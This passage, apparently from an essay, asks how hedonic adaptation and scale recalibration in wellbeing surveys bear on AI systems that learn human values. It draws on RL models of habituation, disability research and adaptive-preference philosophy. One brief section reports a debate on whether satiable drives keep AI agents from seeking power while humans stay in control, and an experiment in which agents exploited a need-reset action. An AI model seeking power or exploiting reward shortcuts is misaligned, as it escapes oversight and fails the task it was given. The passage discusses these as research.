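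The three views apply only if her feeling has changed. If she has merely recalibrated, she has lost no pleasure, and an assistant that followed the defect view would be trying to correct a loss that never happened. An assistant that judged its work by her scores would make a worse mistake. After helping her find the flat, it would see that she gave a 7 both before and after the move, and might decide that she could save money by moving back into a shared flat.

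The Swedish winners' satisfaction scores did not return to normal, as they would have if people always adapted completely or always recalibrated completely. If the winners did recalibrate to some extent, their scores understate how much the money helped them.

### Asking people to remember

One way to separate the explanations is to ask the nurse in 2025 how satisfied she was in 2020. If she remembers accurately and answers on her present scale, she will say 7 / 1.25, or 5.6. We can compare that with her original 7 to measure how far the scale has stretched. Health researchers have used versions of this "then-test" since the late 1970s to study patients whose lives have changed. Brickman's accident victims rated their past happiness at 4.41, well above the controls' 3.32, which may be the same effect in reverse. If paralysis had lowered their idea of a good life, they would have given an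 ordinary past a high score, but they may instead have been nostalgic.

The then-test works only if people remember how they felt. The nurse may have forgotten, or she may remember the cramped flat but not the feeling, and work out how satisfied she must have been by imagining herself there now. The economist Richard Easterlin thinks people make this mistake, which is projection bias again, applied to the past. If he is right, her 5.6 reflects how much she would dislike the old flat today, which is what we would expect if she had adapted to a better one.

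Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, used a simpler memory question, in which members of a British panel said whether they were more satisfied with life than a year earlier, less satisfied or about the same. Suppose an unemployed man scores 5 one year and 6 the next, but says that he is no more satisfied than he was. This method treats the extra point as a change in how he uses the scale. Kaiser found that people's standards for a given score usually rise and fall with their satisfaction, so people whose lives get worse tend to give higher scores for the same level of satisfaction. Unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects on scale use. Some of the recovery in widows' ratings over eight years may therefore reflect a change in how they use the scale. If so, an AI system that relied on those ratings would withdraw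 its help too early.

Spinal injuries can also change what people take the question to be about. Prati and Senik mention research by Schwartz and colleagues, who found that people used a quality-of-life scale quite differently in the five years after such an injury. The method they used could not distinguish a change in how strictly people rated their lives ("recalibration") from a change in what mattered to them. If someone now cares more about her family and less about sport, a value learner should take that into account, but correcting her scores for recalibration could remove the evidence of it.

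### The Easterlin paradox

Easterlin is best known for finding that richer people and richer countries tend to be happier than poorer ones at any one time, but that a country's average life satisfaction barely rises as it grows richer over several decades. Some economists dispute the second finding, which Easterlin attributed to adaptation and comparison. He argued that people's aspirations rise with their own incomes and the incomes of those around them.

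Prati and Senik instead asked what the survey record would look like if recalibration were the whole explanation. They used American surveys from 1959 to 2008 in which people placed themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, and also said where they had stood five years earlier. The average was 6.58 in 1959. In 1964 it was 6.81, but people recalled having been at only 5.92 five years earlier. Over the half century, people kept saying they had moved up by about three quarters of a point in five years, yet the averages showed no clear trend.

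To allow for faulty memory, Prati and Senik questioned 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart. They assumed that neither feelings nor scales change much on average in two weeks, so they attributed any difference between the original and remembered ratings to memory error. People remembered their ratings as 0.12 points lower than they were. After correcting for this at every step, Prati and Senik estimated that American life satisfaction had roughly doubled by 2008 if the scale only shifted, and had grown by about two and a half times if it only stretched. In the stretching case, the average American in 2008 would have scored 17.2 on the 1959 scale.

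Prati and Senik say these figures result from assuming that no adaptation takes place, and a flat line from assuming that no recalibration does. They expect the truth to lie between the two.

The estimates also depend heavily on the assumed memory error of 0.12 points. In the shifted version, the scale moves up by 5.57 points over nine five-year steps, or about 0.62 a step. If people understated their satisfaction of five years earlier by about 0.74 points instead of 0.12, faulty memory would account for the entire shift. Prati and Senik tried values up to 0.6 and still found an increase. They also tested whether memory errors grow with time by asking 557 British people about their past incomes, and found the same average error after two years as after one. That supports their assumption, but people can work out an old salary from a job title, and they have no comparable way to work out how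 satisfied they were five years ago.

In bad times, the correction has the opposite effect. Germans reported higher life satisfaction in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than in earlier years, but in 2022 they remembered 2020 as worse. Ukrainians gave about the same average rating in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. After Prati and Senik corrected for recalibration, satisfaction had fallen by almost two points. A general tendency to disparage the past could not explain these results. But people could have produced the German result by reasoning that a pandemic year must have been bad, whatever they had felt at the time.

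### Where the dispute stands

Prati and Senik also checked whether their corrected index tracks life events better than raw scores do. In a German panel from the 1980s, events such as marriage and unemployment explained about 1.1 per cent of the changes in raw scores and 1.5 to 2.2 per cent of the changes in the corrected index. In a British panel of 990 people, a longer list of events explained about 3 per cent of the changes in raw scores and 10 to 11 per cent of the changes in the corrected index. Childbirth lowered the German parents' raw scores but had a positive estimated effect after the correction, though Prati and Senik found that assuming a larger memory error could make the estimate negative again.

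These results are weaker than they look, because the corrected index depends on memory. In the version without stretching, the index measures the change over a year by subtracting the rating a person remembers from the current rating she gives in the same interview. If a new mother is sure her life was emptier before, she may remember too low a rating, which strengthens the link between childbirth and the index even if she didn't feel worse at the time. The index also predicted better than raw scores who would marry or have a child in the following year. That finding is harder to dismiss, because people couldn't have adjusted their memories to fit events that hadn't happened yet.

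Other research on memory gives reason for caution. Prati and Senik's earlier paper, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, analysed answers from more than 60,000 adults in four countries. Happy people remembered their lives as having improved more than their ratings showed, and unhappy people exaggerated how much theirs had got worse. Prati and Senik treated these discrepancies as errors of recall at the time. But the same discrepancies would make happy people seem to have become stricter in rating their lives and unhappy people more generous, which is the pattern Kaiser attributes to scale use.

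*Shifts in subjective well being scales*, a forum reply, uses another of Prati and Senik's results to argue against recalibration. Members of a German panel looked at nine pictures of how satisfaction might change over time, such as a flat line or a rise followed by a fall, and chose the one that best fitted their own lives. Their choices closely matched their past ratings. The reply argues that this could happen only if people had kept the same scale and remembered well, or if they had changed their scale and misremembered in a way that happened to cancel the change. The first explanation is simpler. But a picture of a line is a crude measure, and a scale that drifted by a tenth of a point each year might not change which picture people chose.

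Prati and Senik also cite Odermatt and Stutzer (2019), who compared people's remembered ratings with their original ones in part of the German panel and concluded that recalibration could not fully explain how life satisfaction changes after major events. Experiments do not settle the matter either. When New Zealand allocated some migration places by lottery, successful applicants earned much more and said their position had improved, but did not report higher well-being. The researchers attributed this to recalibration, but the migrants might have adapted.

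Prati and Senik acknowledge that no study has definitively separated the two processes, and they see little reason to think only one occurs. When they asked Americans directly, 42 per cent said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, 20 per cent said it was lower, and 38 per cent said it had not changed. Older people were less likely to report a change. For now, a learner should treat a rating that has returned to its old level as evidence that the feeling may have faded, but more ratings of the same kind will not remove the uncertainty.

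In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) used long interviews to study how people choose their scores. They question whether researchers can assume that the steps on a scale are equal, that different people use it the same way, and that one person uses it consistently from year to year. A learner that averages its users' ratings, or tracks one user's ratings over time, makes these assumptions too.

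Designers can avoid some of the trouble by asking for comparisons. If the assistant asks the nurse whether she would rather have her present life or her life in 2020, she judges both by the same standard, and it does not matter what she means by a 7. Kaiser and Prati (2025), whom Prati and Senik cite, concluded that such comparative ratings are better by several criteria than separate scores. But her answer may reflect adaptation as well as feeling, since someone used to having her own flat would refuse to go back to living without one even if it no longer gave her any pleasure. Her answer would also depend on her memory. If a system asked only whether people were better off than last year, happy users would report more improvement than they had experienced, and unhappy users would report more decline.

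## What adaptation does for a learning agent

Suppose a treatment could stop the listener's pleasure in her album from fading. On the defect view, she has good reason to take it unless the fading is useful to her. Economists and computer scientists have built models in which fading is useful. In some, a shifting standard helps an agent tell a good option from a slightly better one. In others, it pushes the agent to look for better options and leave those that have become worse.

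### A scale that moves

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) treat happiness as a measuring instrument. They compare evolution to an employer who wants a gatherer to bring home as much fruit as possible and rewards her with happiness. She goes wherever she expects to be happiest. But her happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and she cannot tell two options apart if she expects them to make her almost equally happy.

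Suppose her happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she notices only differences of more than 1. In a lean season, one grove yields 42 pieces of fruit and another yields 48. In a rich season, they yield 82 and 88. The table shows how happy each grove would make her.

| Scale | Lean season (42 or 48) | Rich season (82 or 88) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from 0 to 100 pieces | 4.2 or 4.8 | 8.2 or 8.8 |
| Fixed, from 35 to 55 pieces | 3.5 or 6.5 | 10 or 10 |
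| Moving, 10 pieces either side of the season's average | 3.5 or 6.5 | 3.5 or 6.5 |

On a scale wide enough for every harvest, the two groves feel much the same, so she picks one at random. The narrow fixed scale works in the lean season, but in the rich season both groves hit the top of the scale, so she can't tell them apart. Only the moving scale lets her pick the better grove in both seasons, and on that scale the rich season makes her no happier than the lean one.

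In Rayo and Becker's own model, the best scale is even sharper, with only two levels. She feels as bad as she can about any harvest below what she could expect from her best choice, and as good as she can about any other. Harvests depend partly on luck, so a better grove reaches this threshold more often. In the simplest case, where conditions carry over from one season to the next, the threshold is last season's harvest. Her neighbours' harvests can also raise it, because they show how much of her success came from a good year.

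The argument depends on limits both to the differences she can detect and to how good or bad she can feel. If she could detect any difference, every scale on which more fruit felt better would lead her to the same choice. If happiness had no maximum or minimum, a steep enough fixed scale would let her tell the options apart. So she would choose worse without adaptation only if her brain kept its present limits. The effect of Pearce's proposal to raise the set point also depends on the brain's limits. Adding 10 units to every feeling leaves her choices as clear as before if her brain can produce the extra pleasure. If it cannot, her better options will all feel equally good, as both groves do on the narrow scale in the rich season.

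Rayo and Becker also consider that she might foresee her own adaptation and gather less this season to keep next season's bar low. People could avoid this problem by not noticing that they adapt, and Rayo and Becker point out that people do underestimate their adaptation. Projection bias, which looked like a mistake when it led people to overpay for cars, might therefore help to keep them working. The bias would not be needed if the bar depended on what she could have gathered rather than on what she did gather, because gathering less would then not lower the bar.

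### Learning from a different reward

Rayo and Becker's gatherer already knows how much fruit each choice is likely to bring. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) studies agents that have to learn this. It distinguishes the objective reward, which the designer wants the agent to collect, from the subjective reward, which the agent learns from. The two can differ. For example, a coach who wants a team to win matches may do better to praise good passes than to praise only wins. For people, evolution plays the part of the designer.

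The subjective reward has three parts:

subjective reward = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃(*r* − *ρ*)

Here *r* is the objective reward the agent has just received. *Q* is the agent's estimate, before it acted, of the action's value, including later rewards. The estimate changes with experience, so a reward the agent has come to expect counts for less. This second term is the model's version of habituation. The third term compares the reward with *ρ*, an aspiration level the designer chooses. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ lie between 0 and 1, and Dubey and colleagues searched for the values that earned the most objective reward.

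The first experiments used a grid, usually 7 by 7 squares, with walls, some poisonous squares and some that were hard to leave. One square held food and gave a reward of 1 for each step the agent spent there. The agents learned by trial and error, usually taking the action they estimated to be best and occasionally a random one. The table gives the average objective reward of the best agent of each type.

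| Environment | Reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, and the agent may stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food stays put, but eating sends the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves to another corner every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| As in the second row, on a 13 by 13 grid | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

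The comparing agent collected 59 per cent more than the plain agent in the first environment and twice as much in the second. When the food moved, the agent that used both terms collected more than three times as much as the plain one. *Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) reports similar experiments in which comparison also helped, though less when the food stayed in place. The comparing agent scored 2,272 against the plain agent's 1,859 with stationary food, and 4,171 against 1,587 with moving food.

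Comparison helps an agent explore a corridor of four squares with food at the far end. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets −0.95 on the first square because there is no food there. Its estimate for that square falls below zero, while its estimate for the untried next square is still zero, so it moves on. This repeats until it reaches the food. An agent without an aspiration level gets zero on every empty square, so it wanders because it has no reason to prefer a new square to an old one.

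Habituation helps most when the food moves. If each step's reward counts for 99 per cent of the one before, a plain agent that stays with the food comes to value that square at 100. When the food disappears, this estimate takes a long time to fall, so the agent waits on an empty square. The comparing agent gets a reward of only 0.05 per step there, so its estimate levels off at 5. If it also habituates, its estimate levels off at about 1, and it leaves soonest.

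The habituation results matter more than the headline gains for judging what people would lose if they stopped adapting, because a fixed aspiration level is a standard that does not adapt. When the food stayed in place on the small grid, habituation alone added little or nothing, and adding it to comparison slightly lowered the score. Habituation clearly helped when the environment changed or food was scarce. The listener may have little use for it if her tastes and her record shop stay the same.

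### Less happy and more successful

Dubey and colleagues treat the subjective reward as a simple stand-in for happiness. The comparing agent starts out unhappy and becomes happier as it learns where the food is. The habituating agent enjoys its first few visits to the food, and then its happiness stays steady. In most environments, the agents that collected the most food were moderately unhappy over their lifetimes. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be pleased with every empty square and would probably never find the food.

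But more dissatisfaction does not always help. In one version of the corridor, eating sent the agent back to the first square. When Dubey and colleagues set the aspiration level at 0.6, above the best level of 0.2, the agent visited the first square so often, and came to value it so little, that it began to avoid the food that led back there. Something similar happened on the larger grid, where an agent standing next to the food took three steps to reach it instead of one. Habituation prevented this, because an agent that expected the first square to be terrible found it less bad than expected. Lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through also helped.

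Comparison did not help when the options were nearly alike. Dubey and colleagues gave agents ten slot machines, the best of which paid 1 on average and the others between 0.87 and 0.97. The comparing agent collected 4,786, slightly less than the plain agent's 4,792, and was less happy throughout. In another experiment, the payments drifted constantly, and the best agent raised its aspiration level at every step. It collected 34,609, against 32,220 for the plain agent, while its happiness kept falling.

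The claim that successful agents are less happy depends heavily on how happiness is measured. Subtracting a positive aspiration level from every reward necessarily lowers the total. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that adding a constant to every reward leaves the agent with essentially the same problem and best actions. They therefore define happiness as the difference between how well things turn out and how well the agent expected them to. An agent that knows its world perfectly therefore has an expected happiness of zero, however good or bad that world is.

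### Exploring without dissatisfaction

An agent can also explore because it expects good things from what it has not tried. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) write in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that subtracting a constant from every reward is equivalent to starting the agent with higher estimates. Dubey and colleagues report that they could not reduce comparison to optimistic starting estimates, but the equivalence follows algebraically if the aspiration level never changes and the task has no end. The agent in the corridor starts with estimates of 0 and subtracts 0.95 from each reward. A second agent that starts with estimates of 95 and counts each reward in full will make exactly the same choices. Yet by Dubey and colleagues' measure, only the first agent is unhappy during its search, and it is unhappy at every step.

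This equivalence does not cover habituation or a changing aspiration level, but other methods may replace those too. Dubey and colleagues gave agents ten clearly different slot machines. The plain agent collected 4,384, one with a fixed aspiration level collected 4,649, and one with a rising aspiration level collected 4,796. A standard algorithm that gives a bonus to machines it has seldom tried collected 4,876. It did worse than the comparing agents after the machines' payments were suddenly swapped, but it was not designed for a changing world.

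Engineers also use moving baselines in agents that nobody thinks have feelings. *Reward Centering* (2024) shows that agents in tasks that never end can learn significantly better if they subtract the average of their past rewards. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), a version of this method improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm the researchers tried. The researchers still measured success by the rewards the agents received before the subtraction. A designer can therefore use a moving baseline for learning without using it to measure success. Human brains may not separate learning from enjoyment so neatly, but the fact that a moving baseline helps learning does not by itself show that enjoyment has to fade.

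### Goals that stop attracting

An agent that chooses its own goals has another problem. If it likes reaching the end of a maze, it could stay there or solve the same maze forever. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that it should choose goals by their expected prediction error, which is the total amount by which it expects to be pleasantly surprised. The surprise at each step is

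*δ* = *R* + *γV̂*(next state) − *V̂*(present state)

where *R* is the reward, *V̂* is the agent's estimate of how much reward lies ahead, and *γ* is the discount on later steps. If the estimates stay fixed while the agent adds up the discounted surprises, each later estimate appears once with a plus and once with a minus. They cancel, which leaves

expected prediction error = *V* − *V̂*

where *V* is the true value and *V̂* is the estimate at the start. If a maze is worth 10 and the agent estimates it at 6, the maze has an appeal of 4. Once the agent knows the maze, its estimate is 10 and the appeal is zero. A goal it has no hope of reaching also has an appeal of zero. The agent therefore prefers goals that it can reach but has not yet mastered.

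The agent also gains nothing in the long run by declaring everything rewarding, because its estimates would soon rise to match and the difference would return to zero. It could prolong the surprise by learning more slowly, but Gershman argues that this would reduce the value it obtains. To make that loss matter to the agent, it can use a mixture of value and surprise, *V* − (1 − *α*)*V̂*, in which a fully familiar goal keeps a fraction *α* of its value. With an *α* of 0.3, the maze is still worth 3 once it is fully familiar.

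Gershman connects this to hedonic adaptation but says the proposal is not yet a practical algorithm. The same kind of cancellation made total felt pleasure an absurd measure of the listener's life, but it is useful here because the agent is only deciding what to try next.

### Drives that take turns

A hungry person looks for food, eats, and then turns to something else. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, a blog post about reinforcement learning, argues that loops like this keep people from maximising any one thing. A person needs enough food to get on with her life, but an agent with an unlimited appetite for it would have a reason to keep acquiring resources. The post suggests that AI systems with aims they can satisfy would be safer, and takes the brain as evidence that simple controls can govern a complicated learner. It cites an experiment in which animals that lacked salt for the first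 time sought out salty water they had previously disliked, without any retraining.

Commenters doubted how much safety this provides. One argued that agents content with "enough" can still tend to seek power, since power helps them secure it. Another thought that shifting drives would help only while humans stayed in control of the system.

The post also groups two processes that can have opposite effects. Satiation makes a diner stop eating, while a rising baseline can make her want a better restaurant next year. The agent whose aspiration level rose at every step never had enough, and Dubey and colleagues themselves link habituation and comparison to overconsumption. So satiation may limit how much people pursue any one good at a time, while slower adaptation keeps them pursuing more in total.

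A footnote in the post predicts that many people would remove these controls if they could, to get pleasure without tolerance. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested what happens when artificial agents have a similar option. The agents had three needs that grew over time. They could reduce these needs by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors, and reducing them was rewarding. In a puzzle that required finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal, the agents succeeded in 71 of 80 runs. When Metoyer added an action that reset all the needs at once, the agents succeeded in 2 of 80.

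Agents had more to gain from solving the puzzle than from relying on the reset. Relief could earn an agent at most 0.75 in total, and in every layout that Metoyer checked, some way of solving the puzzle earned more. An ideal agent would have used the reset once or twice and then solved the puzzle. The actual agents kept their needs satisfied but never learned the puzzle and acted almost at random. In one setting, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in all 20 runs.

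This is a warning about giving a beginner satisfaction on demand. It is weaker evidence about adaptation, because pressing a button for relief differs from taking lasting pleasure in real achievements. The agents also started knowing nothing, whereas an adult who stopped adapting would keep what she had learned. Metoyer makes no claim about evolved drives. Agents whose needs kept returning learned no faster than agents whose needs did not, which counts against a simple defence of discontent.

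### From a function to a value

If these models are roughly right about people, then without adaptation people might fail to notice small improvements, stay too long with something that has got worse, or repeat what they have already mastered. A designer who holds the defect view has to weigh these harms against the pleasure gained. But the harms don't show that people value adaptation itself. Pain protects people from burns, yet most would accept a painless warning that worked as well. Someone who values novelty for itself has a separate reason to keep exploring, which doesn't follow from these models and isn't required by them.

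Rayo and Becker also limit their argument to the conditions early humans lived in. A gatherer who stopped looking for better groves might have starved, but a music listener can stop looking for better albums without harm.

An assistant could take over some of the work by keeping a record of what she has not tried, comparing options that feel the same to her, and telling her when her favourite café has got worse. She could then go on enjoying what she has without missing much. Dubey and colleagues mention a related possibility, a "meta-controller" that keeps an agent happy once it performs well enough. Such a controller would need to detect when the world changed, because their contented agents did badly when it did.

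The assistant cannot do all of her exploring, however. It can predict from other listeners' ratings that she will like an album, but neither of them will know until she hears it. Some exploring also changes the person who does it. Someone who learns the violin gains a skill and a new way of hearing music, which an assistant cannot gain for her. If lasting contentment made her less willing to try such things, good recommendations would not fully make up for it.

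### What evidence from people would show

None of these models shows that people would stop learning or striving if their pleasures lasted. The Scottish patient and Pearce's hyperthymic people lead active lives, but their pleasures may still fade, so their cases do not show that people with lasting pleasures would keep learning and striving.

Data on momentary happiness do not settle whether happiness depends on surprise or on reward itself. In a smartphone experiment by Rutledge and colleagues, 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles and reported how happy they were. Gershman cites the results as a sign that people value pleasant surprises. Daswani and Leike fitted their own surprise-based model to the data, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with reported happiness, compared with 0.59 for a model that simply added up rewards. The expected reward in the game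 was close to zero, so surprise and reward were nearly the same. A better test would use a game in which people came to expect large rewards.

Researchers could start by comparing people whose enjoyment lasts with people whose enjoyment declines, giving both groups choices in which the best option changes without warning. Dubey and colleagues' model predicts that people with lasting enjoyment will do about as well as the others until the change, then stay too long with the old option. Rayo and Becker's model predicts that people with lasting enjoyment will have trouble choosing between two good options after conditions improve. If Gershman is right, these people will keep returning to tasks they have mastered.

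If people who adapt slowly also explore less, that would not prove that lasting enjoyment is the cause, since people who dislike change may both explore less and tire of things more slowly. To test this, researchers would need to slow adaptation in a randomly chosen group and follow everyone for months, recording whether they still learned new skills, looked for better jobs and left bad ones. They would also have to measure wanting separately from liking, because a treatment that reduced both adaptation and drive would reveal little about the effect of adaptation. If the treated group enjoyed things for longer and kept learning and striving as before, the case that people need adaptation to motivate them would be much weaker.

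## Getting used to bad things: disability, deprivation and grief

Few people would call it a defect that a man who lost his sight at forty minds it less at sixty, so the defect view needs a way to tell good adaptation from bad. The preference view has the opposite problem because it counts adaptation as part of what people value. If a woman has got used to going hungry and says she is content, an AI system that served her values would leave her hungry.

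### Patients and outsiders

Outsiders usually expect an illness or disability to be worse than the people who have it report. In 2005 Riis and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people, and asked them about their mood several times a day for a week. The patients spent hours attached to a machine several times a week, yet their moods were about as good as the healthy group's. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to feel much worse than the patients did. The gap between what outsiders expect and what people report is smaller for disability in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), disabled people rate their wellbeing somewhat below the population average, though not nearly as low as many non-disabled people assume. The panel studies of people who became completely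 disabled found that some losses in wellbeing last.

Outsiders can also err in the other direction, by underestimating how bad a condition is. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) suspected that this would happen with a condition that has no visible signs. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, they found that pain patients gave life with pain a lower value than people without pain did. So a learner cannot correct outsiders' guesses by adding a fixed amount.

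How bad a disability seems to an AI system can depend greatly on whom it asks, as a study of colostomies shows. After a colostomy, waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag. Some patients later have the operation reversed. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had had a reversal, and 567 members of the public. They used a time trade-off question, which asks how much of their life people would give up to be free of a condition. Someone who values ten years with a colostomy the same as nine without one gives life with a colostomy a value of 0.9. Current and former patients reported similar wellbeing, but former patients, like the public, would have given up much more life than current patients to avoid having a colostomy.

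Suppose, for illustration, that current patients' answers average 0.9 and former patients' answers average 0.7. For someone with ten years to live, a reversal would be worth one year of healthy life by the first figure and three by the second. A learner that used only the wellbeing ratings would conclude that the reversal was worth nothing.

Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients did not remember what living with a colostomy had been like, and instead relied on a theory about how it must have affected their lives. *It must be awful for them* suggests that patients and outsiders may differ without either being wrong, because they judge a condition from different starting points. A former patient who imagines having the bag again is considering a loss, which tends to weigh more than the gain a current patient considers when imagining a reversal. The two groups were also different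 people, so the former patients may always have minded their colostomies more.

### Barnes and the charge of mere adjustment

In *Disability and adaptive preference*, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2009) argues against dismissing disabled people's high ratings of their own lives on the grounds that they have only adjusted to being disabled. By the same reasoning, she argues, someone could tell a gay man that he is happy being gay, or a woman that she is happy being female, only because they have got used to it. Most people now see that as a bad reason to disbelieve them.

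In a later book, *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes adds that dismissing what disabled people say about their lives is often a testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving a speaker too little credence because of prejudice. Barnes also notes that majorities relying on common sense have often badly misjudged how well women, gay people or racial minorities were living.

Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, accepts much of this but separates three claims that a disabled person might make:

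- She values being disabled and would not wish it away.
- Her disability does not make her worse off, or would not in a just society.
- Disabled people in general are no worse off than others, or would not be in a just society.

Marsh thinks that failing to believe the first claim is usually unjust, since the person making it is in the best position to know what she values. The second claim compares her life with one she may never have had. A woman deaf from birth knows she likes her life but doesn't know what hearing would have been like. The same limit applies to a hearing man who is sure he would have been less happy deaf, and to Marsh, who admits to not really knowing whether life as a lawyer in Australia would have been worse than life as a philosopher in Minnesota.

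The third claim has the least support from testimony because disabled people disagree about it. Eric Steinhart, whom Marsh quotes, writes that he has depression and osteoarthritis, and calls these disabilities "natural evils" that would be bad even without stigma. Even one person's answers can support different conclusions. Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of those who rated their happiness, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Yet 58 per cent of respondents did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. It seems that at least some of the people who were happy did not want to be resuscitated.

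Averages can hide such differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two life-saving procedures with different side effects. One always moderately restricts the patient's range of movement. The other does no harm in 98 per cent of cases but causes total paralysis and severe chronic pain in the other 2 per cent. The average harm might be about the same, but many patients would care a great deal which procedure they had. A learner advising an individual therefore needs the spread of outcomes for that person's condition, because an average for "disability" is of little use.

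Barnes's argument gives a learner good reason to believe a user who says she values being disabled. It doesn't show that people never adjust to things that are bad for them. The best-known examples of such adjustment come from poverty.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fox to illustrate adaptive preferences, which are preferences a person forms by adjusting to limited options. If we measure welfare by how far people get what they want, keeping the grapes from the fox does not reduce his welfare, because he no longer wants them. Elster thought this was a good reason to doubt the measure.

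The economist Amartya Sen applied the point to people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they have learned to want little. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although Sen saw no reason to think the widows were healthier. A learner that sent doctors to whoever complained would have sent nearly all of them to the men. The survey can't show whether the widows had stopped feeling ill, had come to regard feeling ill as normal, or thought it useless to complain.

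In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no clean water. They had not considered these conditions wrong, or even unhealthy, until a government programme encouraged them to compare their lives with others'. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure certain capabilities for everyone, such as the ability to be healthy and get an education, whether or not people have learned to want them.

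Research on stress suggests how people might come to accept such conditions. *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* (Hartwig, Bhat and Peters, 2022) reports that about two thirds of people habituate to a stressful experience when it recurs. In one experiment, volunteers went through the same social stress test on five consecutive days. Some had a steep rise in the stress hormone cortisol on the first day and almost none after that, while others reacted strongly every time. Those who habituated also had higher self-esteem and were less likely to be depressed.

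Hartwig and colleagues model a person's goals as a probability distribution over the situations she expects to be in. Habituation widens the distribution, so she tolerates situations far from her goal. Suppose she aims for an income of 10 and gets 4. If the distribution is bell-shaped, the main part of the penalty for missing her goal is the square of the shortfall divided by twice the variance. With a variance of 4, that is 36/8, or 4.5. If habituation raises the variance to 16, this part falls to 36/32, or about 1.1. She still aims for 10, but missing it troubles her far less. This is a model, not a finding about poor people, but a system that learns human values should allow for the possibility that someone can become calm about poverty while still wanting more.

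The philosopher Serene Khader objects to much of the literature on adaptive preferences because it treats poor women as if they could not think for themselves. A woman who eats last and eats least may know that she is hungry, but have decided that it matters more for her husband to be strong enough to keep his job. If the family had more food, she would eat more. An AI system that classed her choice as a distorted preference would be wrong about her, and might overrule the judgement that was keeping her family fed. Uma Narayan similarly criticises Western writers who portray women in other countries as "dupes of patriarchy" when the women are bargaining within limits they understand well.

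Some philosophers call a preference adaptive when the person did not form it autonomously, and others when it is bad for her wellbeing. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither definition justifies the claim that disabled people's judgements of their own lives are distorted in general.

Much of the danger comes from using one label to support two conclusions. If the Bengal widows' answers were a poor guide to their health, that was a reason to offer them doctors, but not to treat them against their will.

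### Telling adjustment from learning

Someone may stop wanting a thing because she has learned that it is not worth having, or because she has deliberately made peace with not having it. Elster distinguished both from the case of the fox in the sour grapes fable, who stopped wanting the grapes without noticing the change. Khader defines a harmful adaptive preference as one that conflicts with basic flourishing, that the person formed in bad conditions, and that she would probably change in better conditions after thinking it over. Elster's distinction and Khader's definition together suggest four tests.

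| Test | Sign of mere adjustment | Sign of learning or acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Make the lost option available (Elster) | She wants it again | Her new preference lasts |
| Compare what she disparages with what she praises (Elster) | She disparages what she cannot have | She values what she has and admits what she lacks |
| Find out how the change came about (Elster) | It happened without her noticing | She discovered something or worked at it |
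| Offer better conditions and a chance to reflect (Khader) | She changes her mind | She keeps her view |

The colostomy study comes close to carrying out the first test. The former patients got back what they had lost, and they valued life with a colostomy about as poorly as the public did. If they had learned from living with one that it was not so bad, they should still have thought so after it was reversed. By Elster's test, then, the current patients seem merely to have adjusted. But if Smith and colleagues are right about memory, the former patients may have learned something true and then forgotten it, and applying the test would wrongly classify their earlier knowledge as sour grapes.

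The second test favours much of the testimony that Barnes defends. Marsh considers a deaf person who says she misses beautiful music and the voices of people she loves, but can feel music and belongs to a deaf community she would not otherwise have known. Unlike the fox, who calls the grapes sour, she acknowledges the value of what she lacks.

The third test depends on people's knowledge of their own history, which is often poor. The fourth is the most useful to a learner because nobody has to guess what the person would say. But reflection guided by an outsider can turn into persuasion, and a learner that kept arguing until she agreed would have learned nothing about what she valued before.

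### Recovering from a death

Grief differs from deprivation because nobody can give back what the person has lost. Moller (2007), in *Love and Death*, starts from research in which many bereaved husbands and wives, often a majority, returned to normal within a few months. In one study, the effect on symptoms of depression and general psychopathology was significant only at two months. About a tenth of bereaved people became much happier. (Life satisfaction recovered far more slowly in the German panel, but Moller's argument applies to anyone who recovers quickly, however many such people there are.)

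Moller thinks these people did love their husbands or wives, since they made sacrifices for them and suffered when they suffered. *Grief and Recovery* (Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder, 2017) adds evidence from a study that followed roughly 1,500 married people for nearly ten years. Those who coped well after their spouse died had been in marriages much like everyone else's.

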